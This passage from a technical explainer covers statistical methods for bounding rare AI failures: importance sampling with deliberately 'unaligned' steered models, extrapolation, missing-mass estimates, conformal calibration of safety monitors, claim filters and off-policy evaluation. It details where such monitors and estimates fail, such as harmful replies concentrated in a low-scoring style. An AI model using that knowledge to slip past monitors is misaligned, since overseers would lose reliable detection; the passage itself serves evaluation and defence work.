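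That method has to find such an input, so Wu and Hilton also tried one that doesn't. It splits the model's internal activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real inputs into over four billion synthetic ones. This second method also beat direct sampling, but it assumes that the uncorrelated parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that they may not be, which can bias the estimate.

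Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of inputs. Let p(y) be the probability that the successor writes response y to a given prompt, and q(y) the probability that an altered, less safe model writes it. Then

chance that the successor fails = average of [p(y)/q(y) × fail(y)] over responses drawn from the altered model,

where fail(y) is 1 if y is a failure and 0 if not. The likelihood ratio p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight.

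Suppose the successor recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 replies and the altered model once in ten. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 are dangerous. If each dangerous reply has a weight of 1/10,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 1 in 100,000. In 500 replies from the successor, the company would almost certainly have seen no dangerous replies. The estimate requires no assumption about the shape of a tail, and it is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, provided the altered model can produce every failing response that the successor can.

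Angell and colleagues built the altered model by comparing the target model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. A larger multiple produces more harmful text, but also text that the original model would hardly ever write. They therefore added the option of mixing the original model's probabilities back in, and used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

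There is little evidence below that level. The check compared the estimates with direct samples of 10,000 responses per query, and left out queries whose samples contained no harmful responses. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 has a harm probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by counting harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero on the same request and 14% on a reworded version.

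Long responses are a further problem because a response's weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If the successor's probability is 20% higher than the altered model's at each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 80 million, and a single such response can outweigh all the others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model to fail often while keeping the responses' weights stable. For events that a program can check, such as whether certain tokens appear, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Yang and colleagues used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters because checking such small probabilities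 takes so many samples.

### Failures the altered model does not make

Testers can also get a trend by altering the model. In May 2026 a forum post described *logit-path extrapolation*, which blends the next-token probabilities of two models, one safe and one less safe, in varying proportions. The tester measures the failure rate for blends in which failures are common and extends the trend to the safe model alone. In experiments with Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly along a straight line. The post reported that this took up to 30 times fewer *rollouts* (complete sampled responses) than direct sampling. However, that figure is for distinguishing prompts that the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 tries from prompts that it never obeyed, which is easier than estimating a rate.

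A commenter objected that the less safe model may fail in different ways from the safe one. Suppose the successor recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 replies by misplacing a decimal point, and once in 10,000 by confusing two drugs with similar names. The altered model misplaces decimal points in half its replies but confuses the drugs no more often than the successor does. As the company blends in more of the altered model, only the decimal errors become more common. Extrapolating that trend back to the successor alone therefore gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 times higher.

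Reweighting fails in the same case. A batch of 1,000 replies from the altered model has a 90% chance of containing no drug mix-ups, and the estimate is then again 11 times too low. If one mix-up appears, it has a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 9 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but no single batch gives one close to the true value. Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. The batches without mix-ups also look the most trustworthy, because their weights are nearly equal and their error bars are narrow.

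Reichherzer and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, using a method called ALE. It reverses the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's next-token probabilities, then continues in the same direction past the model's state before fine-tuning until failures become common. The tester labels about 1,000 responses at that point. The share of failures gives the height of the trend line, and the way each failing response's probability changes along the path gives the line's slope, so one batch is enough. Reweighting the same batch gives a second estimate.

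Of 41 extrapolated rates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. On longer coding tasks, the results depended on whether the amplified model wrote the same faulty programs as the target:

| Share of the target's failures that the amplified model also produced | Extrapolated rate ÷ counted rate | Reweighted rate ÷ counted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (first task) | 1.31 | 0.013 |
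| 0% (second task) | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% (first task) | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the top row, reweighting gave about one eightieth of the true rate, and even the top of its 95% interval was only one fiftieth of the true rate. Extrapolation did better than the objection implies, though with so few tasks this may be partly luck. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated rate and use the reweighted one as a cross-check. A hundredfold gap between the two is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In the example of the two drugs, both methods usually give the same wrong answer, 1 in 100,000. A tester also can't know the share in the left-hand column, because calculating it requires the large direct sample that the method is meant to replace.

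ALE suits a company whose new model is a fine-tuned version of its previous one, since one batch yields failure rates for both. It requires the full next-token probabilities of both models, which must share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The evidence so far comes from short pieces of code written by one model.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than an altered one. They repeatedly shift sampling toward partial responses whose internal activations suggest that a failure is coming. This should help with failures that show early signs, but much less with others.

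None of these methods lowers the guaranteed limit. The company could avoid huge weights by drawing half its n responses from the unaltered successor and computing the weights against the combined distribution, so that no weight exceeds 2. But a failure that the altered model never makes could then show up only in the n/2 responses from the unaltered successor, and the company could miss it even at a rate as high as 6/n. An estimate far below the floor always relies on a belief about which failures the altered model can reproduce.

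### Kinds of conversation missing from the sample

Some kinds of situation that customers will bring up are also too rare to appear in the test. If the company sorts conversations into kinds, say by topic and tools in use, the total probability under P of the kinds absent from the test is the *missing mass*. The company can estimate it from the test sample, even though the sample contains no examples of those kinds.

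The idea comes from Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book, and some sequences were more likely than others, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to use a sample of earlier choices to estimate how likely it was that the current one had come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

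The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the share of sampled items that are each the only one of their kind. If 200 of 10,000 test conversations are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next conversation is of an unseen kind is about 2%.

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 conversations and check whether its kind occurs among the other 9,999. It does for all but the 200 singletons. Because the draws are exchangeable, the set-aside conversation is statistically equivalent to a new one, so a new conversation should be of an unseen kind about 2% of the time. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it applies to a sample with one conversation fewer, but the bias is at most 1/n.

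McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, turned this estimate into a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of n independent draws,

missing mass ≤ share of singletons + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

At 95% confidence and n = 10,000, the second term is 4.56 × 0.0202, or 9.2 percentage points. The company can therefore guarantee only that unseen kinds make up at most 11.2% of conversations. Reducing that term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 conversations.

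The estimate is much more accurate than this margin suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n. For 10,000 conversations, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. Chebyshev's inequality uses the mean squared error to limit how often large errors occur, and here it implies that the error exceeds about 3.5 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

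The company can get a still better limit with the exact method for counting failures. It lists the kinds of situation in the first 9,000 conversations and counts how many of the last 1,000 belong to none of them. If 20 do, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 2.9%. This limit holds for the missing mass of the first 9,000, and therefore also for that of all 10,000, which cannot be larger.

All of these figures depend on how the company defines a kind. If two conversations are of the same kind only when their text is identical, nearly every conversation is a singleton and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are coding and everything else, the estimate is zero. A useful definition groups conversations that the successor is likely to handle equally well, but this grouping is a judgment about the model that the company can't check from the count. The company also has to settle the definition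 before it looks at the sample, since it could otherwise merge singletons into larger groups until the estimate looked good.

If the kind of situation depends only on a customer's opening request, and customers don't change what they ask when the model changes, the company can check what share of the requests in the predecessor's two years of logs belong to kinds that the successor's test never included. It can then write tests for the most common of those kinds.

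The Good-Turing estimate covers only how often unseen kinds come up, not how the successor behaves in them. If all 10,000 conversations passed, the 3/n rule adds a little. It applies to the whole of P, so failures in seen and unseen kinds together make up at most 0.03% of conversations. If unseen kinds account for 2% of conversations, the successor fails in at most 1.5% of conversations of those kinds.

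Both limits hold only under P. Suppose one of the unseen kinds of situation is a nurse asking what dose to give a premature baby. Such requests make up 1 in 100,000 conversations under P, and the successor gets them wrong every time. This is consistent with every figure above, and none of those figures limits how common such requests can become under Q.

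## Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

A company that can't prove its model rarely misbehaves can put a monitor between the model and its customers. Suppose a separate program gives each of the successor's replies a suspicion score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The company wants the monitor to catch 99% of harmful replies, and it sets the threshold using 999 replies that people have confirmed as harmful.

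In *split conformal prediction*, the company scores the n harmful replies, ranks them from most to least suspicious, and sets the threshold at the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate it will accept. Here that rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The monitor then flags any reply that scores at least as high as the threshold. "Split" means that the company keeps the calibration replies separate from the data it used to build the monitor.

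### Why the 990th score is enough

Suppose the successor produces another harmful reply, and we rank it with the 999 calibration replies from most to least suspicious, breaking ties at random. If the new reply is exchangeable with the calibration replies, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. This is the only step that needs exchangeability. The new reply then has a 99% chance of ranking in the top 990. When it does, at most 989 calibration replies rank above it, so its score is at least the 990th-highest calibration score, and the monitor flags it.

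The proof uses only ranks, so it works for any scoring program, however bad. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score. If the suspicion scores were random noise, the monitor would catch 99% of harmful replies by flagging 99% of all replies. The company therefore has to measure false alarms separately. If the monitor flags 3% of harmless replies, reviewers must read about 300,000 of them for every 10 million the successor writes.

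The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new reply, which matters when examples are scarce. With 100 harmful examples, the formula gives 101 × 0.99 = 99.99, which rounds up to 100, so the company has to use the 100th score, the lowest it has. The 99th score would catch only 99 in 101 harmful replies, or 98.0%.

If the target miss rate is too low, no calibration score can serve as the threshold. Suppose the company has 999 harmful examples and wants a miss rate of 0.05%. The formula then gives the 1,000th of 999 scores, which doesn't exist. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define such a value as infinite, so here the monitor flags everything. No finite threshold would guarantee the target, because a new harmful reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being less suspicious than all the calibration replies, and the sample doesn't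 limit how much less. In general, with n examples, the monitor can guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) only by flagging everything. A target of one miss in a million would need at least 999,999 harmful examples.

Even 999 are hard to find, as with the confirmed failures needed to audit a grader. If the company provokes them with hostile prompts, they may look more suspicious than the ones customers get by accident, and then the ranks are no longer equally likely. (Weighted and adaptive versions of the method can repair this step when the company knows how the two sources differ, or learns it from feedback.)

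### The model behaves as before

The guarantee limits the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses, but not how often the successor produces them. It holds whatever that rate is, since every calibration example was a harmful reply. Suppose 0.1% of the successor's replies are harmful, the monitor catches 99% of those, and reviewers stop every harmful reply it flags. About one reply in 100,000 is then harmful and reaches a customer. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies to 1%, about one in 10,000 gets through, even if the monitor still catches 99%. To bound the harm that reaches customers, the company needs a bound on the successor's rate of harmful replies as well as on the monitor's miss rate.

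The monitor's guarantee, like the judge's certificate, doesn't carry over from one model to its successor. Recalibrating the monitor requires harmful replies from the successor, and a better model produces fewer of them.

Most uses of conformal prediction add a similar wrapper to a model. In Angelopoulos and Bates's standard example, an image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the score is 1 minus the probability of the true label. Calibration gives a threshold, and the method returns every label whose score doesn't exceed it. The true label is in this set with probability at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if ties are broken at random. The set may contain one label for an easy photograph and several for a hard one, but the classifier itself is no more accurate than before.

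### Errors that come in degrees

Some errors are partial. Suppose the successor writes long reports, and the monitor highlights harmful passages for the reviewer. If the monitor finds eight of a report's ten harmful passages, the company may want to count this as a loss of 0.2 instead of a complete miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter.

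Let λ be the strictness of the threshold, L_i(λ) the loss on calibration example i, and B the largest possible loss. The company picks the least strict λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule uses B, the largest possible loss, in place of the unknown loss on the next report. Suppose the company knew that loss and chose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 reports is at most α. By exchangeability, the next report is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. Using B instead gives a setting at least as strict, and a stricter setting never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

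With 999 reports, a 1% target and losses between 0 and 1, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. If each loss is either 0 or 1, this allows nine misses, which gives the 990th score again. The limit falls as the maximum possible loss rises. If a single loss can be as high as 10 and the target is still an average of 0.01, the calibration losses must add up to zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They allowed the software to miss up to 10% of polyp pixels on average and calibrated it on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The miss rate must therefore have exceeded 10% in many splits, which the guarantee permits because it bounds only the average.

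The requirement that the loss never rises is essential. Suppose the company wants to limit the share of highlighted passages that are harmless. Highlighting more passages can raise or lower this share. For losses that can either rise or fall, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

They also give a repair, which replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss. Correcting the average gives a lower risk curve, but the method then compares that curve with α directly, without the allowance for the next example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises makes the procedure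 stable, meaning roughly that one more example hardly changes the result. Second, stability controls the risk, so other stable procedures can control it too.

### A company calibrates once

The guarantees so far are averages over calibration sets as well as over new replies. If the company drew 999 new harmful replies every morning and reset the threshold, its miss rate would average at most 1% over many days. If it calibrates once and uses the same threshold for a year, its miss rate could be above 1%.

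Vladimir Vovk, who began developing conformal prediction with collaborators in the late 1990s, gave a PAC version of the guarantee for a single calibration set in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). If the scores have no ties, the share of harmful replies that the monitor catches follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the company's case these parameters are 990 and 10. The average miss rate is 1%, but the actual rate falls between 0.54% and 1.57% for 90% of calibration sets, and is above 1% for 46% of them.

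Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples sufficient for most purposes, because with a 90% target, coverage will then typically fall between 88% and 92%. That seems reasonable for labeling photographs, but a monitor with a 1% target, calibrated on the same number of examples, can let through 50% more harmful replies than the company planned for.

The company can get a PAC guarantee by choosing a stricter threshold:

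| Threshold among 999 scores | Calibration replies missed | Average miss rate | Chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990th | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 995th | 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 998th | 1 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 999th | 0 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

With the 995th score, the company can state with 95% confidence that this particular monitor misses at most 1% of harmful replies. The calculation is the same as for the Clopper-Pearson limit, and Vovk notes that his result is close to ordinary bounds from held-out data.

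*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides PAC guarantees for general losses, including those that can rise as the threshold gets stricter. The company lists candidate thresholds in advance and tests, for each, the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. The test gives a *p-value*, an upper bound on the chance that a threshold with too high a risk would do this well by luck. For a 1% target, four misses in 999 give a p-value of 2.9%, and five give 6.7%. The company may use any threshold whose hypothesis it rejects, and if it rejects none, it gets no certificate.

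Testing more thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To keep that chance at 5% across 100 candidates, the union bound allows each test 0.05%, so a threshold passes only if it misses at most one calibration reply. *Fixed sequence testing* allows each test the full 5%, so a threshold can pass with four misses. The company must choose an order before it sees the calibration data, say from strictest to loosest, then test the candidates in that order and stop at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

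Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α, though a particular threshold may do worse. Learn then Test gives a threshold whose risk is at most α, except in a fraction δ of calibration sets, where the risk could be much higher. The Learn then Test guarantee is more useful for a monitor that stays in place for a year, but it requires a stricter threshold, which causes more false alarms.

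### Coverage for each situation

None of this prevents the misses from being concentrated in one kind of situation. Vovk showed this with a spam filter calibrated on 999 messages to exclude the correct label 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, it excluded the correct label for 3.64% of ordinary emails but 9.06% of spam. When he calibrated separately on each type of message, the error rates were 5.10% for ordinary emails and 5.15% for spam.

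The company's monitor avoids this imbalance because its calibration set contains only harmful replies, but harmful replies also differ from one another. Suppose 1% of them recommend a dangerous dose in the calm tone of sound medical advice, and the monitor gives those replies the lowest scores. It can then miss every one of them and still catch 99% of harmful replies.

Vovk proved, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee 99% coverage in every individual situation without assumptions about the distribution. The idea of the proof is to find a region of situations so rare that the calibration sample almost certainly contains none of them, and then to change the right answers there.

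For the monitor, the argument starts with a small cluster of very similar conversations, replies included, and two worlds that differ only in how people judge those replies. In one world they judge every reply harmless, and in the other, harmful. Because the cluster is small, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the monitor treats the cluster the same way in both. It has to flag the replies 99% of the time if they are harmful, so it must flag them nearly as often if they are harmless. The argument applies to any such cluster, so a monitor with this guarantee has to flag nearly everything. When the method predicts a number instead of a label, the same argument leads to intervals of infinite length.

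The theorem has an exception for individual situations that have positive probability. If thousands of customers send exactly the same question and get the same reply, the company can calibrate on those cases alone. Every finite text could have positive probability, but most long conversations never recur, so the exception rarely helps.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was achievable, one that holds for every group of situations above a minimum size rather than for every situation. A simple way to achieve it is to lower the overall miss rate. Suppose the company wants to catch 99% of harmful replies in every group that makes up at least a tenth of them. If it misses at most 0.1% overall, then even if all the misses fall in one such group, the miss rate there is at most 1%. With 999 examples, this means using the lowest score as the threshold. Barber and colleagues proved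 that no distribution-free method does essentially better. To protect groups as small as 1% of harmful replies in the same way, the company would need an overall miss rate of 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 examples.

Average coverage still implies a weaker guarantee for most situations. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality, which limits how common high-risk situations can be when the average failure rate is low. If coverage is 99% overall, it is at least 90% in at least nine situations out of ten. If the guarantee must hold in 99 situations out of 100, the guaranteed coverage drops to zero. Colombo points out that the bound therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

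Colombo gets a better bound by measuring how much coverage varies between situations. He measured this variance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 95% coverage target. Using it would raise the guaranteed coverage for nine images in ten from 50% to about 70%, before allowing for measurement error. That error could be large, because he estimates the coverage at each image from only a handful of similar images.

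### Groups named in advance

The company can get a guarantee for specific groups if it names them before calibrating. For example, it can sort harmful replies into medical, legal and other topics and set a threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each topic. This takes more data, because a 1% target requires at least 99 harmful examples per topic. With only 60 harmful legal replies, the monitor would have to flag every legal reply. Vovk similarly advises against letting a typical category shrink below about 100 examples.

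The monitor also has to identify which group a new reply belongs to. This is easy when replies are grouped by conversation topic but harder when they are grouped by type of harm, which nobody knows before a review. In that case, the monitor can check the reply against each type's threshold and flag it if it crosses any.

Groups can also overlap, as when a reply is both medical and in Welsh. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for each sufficiently common group and using the most cautious one that applies. This gives useful answers only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure its complexity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of data points that the groups can divide in every possible way. They show that when this number exceeds roughly twice the sample size, the prediction sets may have to be as large as if every group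 were protected.

This does little to protect against a new kind of harm. If the monitor puts that harm in a catch-all group, the replies that contain it can again be the ones the monitor misses.

### Filtering unsupported claims

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto used conformal prediction to remove false statements from language models' answers. Their method splits each answer into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) both describe the procedure.

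Suppose the assistant writes a biography with five claims, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the claims scored 0.70 and 0.30 are false. The filter must remove everything scored 0.70 or below to leave only true claims, so this biography gets the value 0.70. The company computes this value for 99 biographies that people have checked. For a 90% target, it ranks the values from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its threshold. By the same rank argument as before, a new biography then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. If the threshold is 0.85, the filter keeps only two claims from the five-claim biography, removing the true claim scored 0.60 along with the two false ones.

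In the rank argument, each whole answer counts as one example, so the argument holds even though errors within an answer tend to occur together. But a filter can only delete, so if the model leaves out the fact the customer needed, the filtered answer will still lack it.

A filter can also meet its target by deleting everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Suppose the highest-scoring claim is false in 20% of answers. For 90% of answers to be free of false claims, the filter has to empty at least half of that 20%, because it can't remove the top claim without removing all the others. It will also empty every accurate answer whose top claim scores no higher than the threshold.

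Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that at high factuality targets, the filtered answers were often too empty to be useful. They studied models that receive a reference text along with each question, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The tasks came from 601 biographies, 12,446 competition mathematics problems, and 10,000 real search queries.

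One proposal is to report how many answers keep at least one claim, and to measure accuracy only on those. Suppose a filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 36 of the remaining 40 contain only true claims. The usual measure gives 96% accuracy because it counts the empty answers as correct. Accuracy on the remaining 40 is 90%.

Chen and colleagues also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another worked as well as scoring programs as asking a language model for its confidence, or better, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. Results may be somewhat worse in ordinary use, because the experiments assumed that every question came with a text containing enough information to answer it.

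Later methods change the filter's guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. A 10% limit of this kind would allow one false claim in every ten-claim answer, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee at 90% allows false claims in at most a tenth of answers. The share can rise when the filter deletes a true claim, so conformal risk control applies only with one of the repairs for non-monotone losses.

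In a mathematical solution, a true step may make no sense once the filter has removed the step before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps the dependencies between claims and keeps only coherent sets of claims. The method assumes that the true dependencies are known, but the paper notes that they may not be in practice.

Small samples limit these guarantees as much as they limit the monitor's. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a filter on 60 questions that require combining several documents, with targets of 90% and 95% and 100 random splits. If half the questions go to calibration, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 calibration values, so one badly scored false claim can set the threshold for every question. The 100 splits reuse the same 60 questions, so they show only how much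 the result varies within that set.

Mistakes in labeling claims as true or false carry over into the guarantee, as they do with any grader. Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to label claims, and compared a sample of its labels with human labels.

Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the distribution of questions changed or distracting material was added, and they conclude that calibration data must closely match deployment. The filter, like the monitor, therefore needs recalibrating when the successor replaces the predecessor.

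## Judging a new model from an old model's record

The company has a few thousand graded conversations from the successor and two years of records from the predecessor. The old record is far larger and includes what happened after each reply, which tests often can't show. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a record to estimate how well a different model would have done. A *policy* is any rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, so both models are policies.

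The approach is most useful when even a short trial of the new policy could do harm. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives medical diagnosis and the automatic dosing of an anesthetic as examples. A chat company can grade a new model's text without showing it to customers. But if the model also changes customers' accounts, nobody knows whether a change worked until the customer has used the account for a while. Replaying old conversations through the new model doesn't show whether its changes would work, because the recorded outcomes followed the old model's actions.

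### Reweighting one decision

Suppose the assistant can handle a billing complaint by changing the account itself (option A) or by walking the customer through the change (option B). The predecessor picked each option half the time. The successor would pick A 60% of the time. In a log of 10,000 complaints, A failed 50 times out of 5,000 and B failed 150 times out of 5,000.

The predecessor's failure rate was therefore 2%. To estimate the successor's rate, the company can count each complaint about A as 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 complaints and each complaint about B as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 complaints. The estimate is (50 × 1.2 + 150 × 0.8)/10,000, or 1.8%, which matches the direct calculation, 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3%.

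In general, write π₀(a|s) for the probability that the predecessor takes action a in situation s, π(a|s) for the successor's probability, and f(s, a) for the chance of a failure after that action. Then

Σ π(a|s) · f(s, a) = Σ π₀(a|s) · [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] · f(s, a),

because π₀ cancels on the right. The left side is r(s), the successor's chance of failure in situation s. The right side is an average over the predecessor's actions, with each one weighted by the likelihood ratio in square brackets. Averaging over situations gives the successor's misbehavior rate, provided both models face the same mix of situations.

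This is importance sampling again, except that the company can't build a model that fails often and has to use the predecessor's record as it is.

A whole conversation has a probability too. It is a product of the model's choices and of everything else that happened, such as what the customer typed and what the tools returned. Customers and tools respond to a given action in the same way whichever model took it, so those factors cancel in the ratio. What remains is

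w = product over all steps t of π(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t).

The company therefore needs only the two probabilities for each logged action, not a model of its customers. Over many logs, the errors in the weighted average cancel out.

### Long conversations

These products vary enormously. In the billing example, the weight under the predecessor is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its mean is 1 and its mean square is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. If the assistant makes an independent choice like this at every step, the mean square of the product after T steps is 1.04^T.

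*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard way to express the loss, the *effective sample size*. This is the number of runs from the new policy that would give an estimate about as good as the one from the log, roughly the number of logged runs divided by the mean squared weight.

| Steps per run | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 logged runs |
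|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 9,600 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 300 | 129,000 | 0.08 |

The absurd-looking result in the last row arises because the predecessor rarely produces runs like the successor's. Over 300 steps, about half of the successor's runs contain 180 or more A's, but only about three in 10,000 of the predecessor's do. Those three logged runs have to represent half of the successor's behavior, so each has a weight of 420 or more, while a typical logged run has a weight of 0.002.

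A company that computes the effective sample size from its own log may not notice the problem. The usual formula never gives less than 1, and if the log contains none of the rare runs, the weights look much more even than they should.

Language models make a choice at every token, so their runs are long. A mean squared weight of only 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. The company could shorten the product by treating only important choices, such as which tool the assistant calls, as actions and ignoring the wording. It would then have to assume that the wording doesn't affect the outcome, or that both models word things alike.

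### A guaranteed bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh score each run between 0 and 1, call this score the *return*, and compute a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on the new policy's average return. The company could score a conversation 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A lower bound of 99% on the successor's average return is then an upper bound of 1% on its misbehavior rate.

The usual inequalities are nearly useless for this. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest value a data point could take, which is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, in the billing example with 100 steps. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the margin is about a million, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. An inequality by Maurer and Pontil uses the observed variance instead, but it still has a term containing the largest possible value, divided by n rather than by the square root of n.

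Thomas and colleagues solve the problem by truncation. They choose a cap c and replace every weighted return above c with c itself. Capping can only lower the average, so any valid lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. With a single cap for all runs, their bound at confidence 1 − δ is

average return ≥ m − √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where m and V are the mean and variance of the capped values in the sample. The largest possible weight no longer appears, only the cap.

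The cap has to be low enough to keep the last term small, but not so low that it removes too much of the average. It also has to be chosen independently of the data used in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with a twentieth of the runs and compute the bound on the rest. The runs may come from several old policies, which suits a company whose old model went through a few versions in two years.

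They compared the methods on a simplified version of the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They logged 100,000 runs of 20 steps under one policy and used them to evaluate a better policy. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest they saw was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The best cap was around 100.

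| Method | 95% lower bound on the average return |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil's inequality | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

The last two methods add nothing, because we know without any data that the return is at least 0. Anderson's inequality does fairly well because it depends on the largest value in the sample rather than the largest possible value. But Thomas and colleagues don't know how to apply it to runs from several policies.

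Their second test used a simulator, built from records of a large company's website, in which a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user. The old policy got clicks on 0.38% of its choices and the new one on 0.43%. The truncated bound needed about 2 million logged runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the new policy was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of daily visitors can collect that many, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that a robotics laboratory can't.

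The company wants to show that failures are almost absent, which is harder still. Even if every logged complaint in the single billing decision ended well, the weighted returns would still vary between 0.8 and 1.2, and that variation enters the bound as uncertainty about the successor. Proving a misbehavior rate below 0.1% this way takes about 315,000 logged decisions, compared with 3,000 direct tests.

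*Bootstrapping with Models* also describes an alternative, the *bootstrap*, which needs less data but gives only approximate bounds. It redraws the logged runs at random, with replacement, many times and measures how much the estimate varies. It can't redraw a run that the log doesn't contain, so if the three runs that matter are missing, it will give a narrow interval around a wrong number.

### Avoiding the long product

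Other methods avoid multiplying ratios over the whole run by assuming more about the problem.

One family of methods weights each step using the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit the state where it occurs. Suppose a policy sets insulin doses, and the patient's future depends only on current blood sugar. If the new policy brings patients to some level twice as often as the old one, each logged step from that level gets a weight of 2, times the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. The weights no longer have to grow exponentially with the length of the run. But the state has to contain everything that affects the future, and the analyst has to estimate how often the new policy would visit each state, though nobody has run it.

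This alone helps little with a chat assistant. The situation includes the whole conversation so far, and each conversation can arise by only one route, so the ratio of visits is the same long product as before. The company could summarize conversations by a few features, such as topic and mood, but it would then have to assume that nothing else in them matters.

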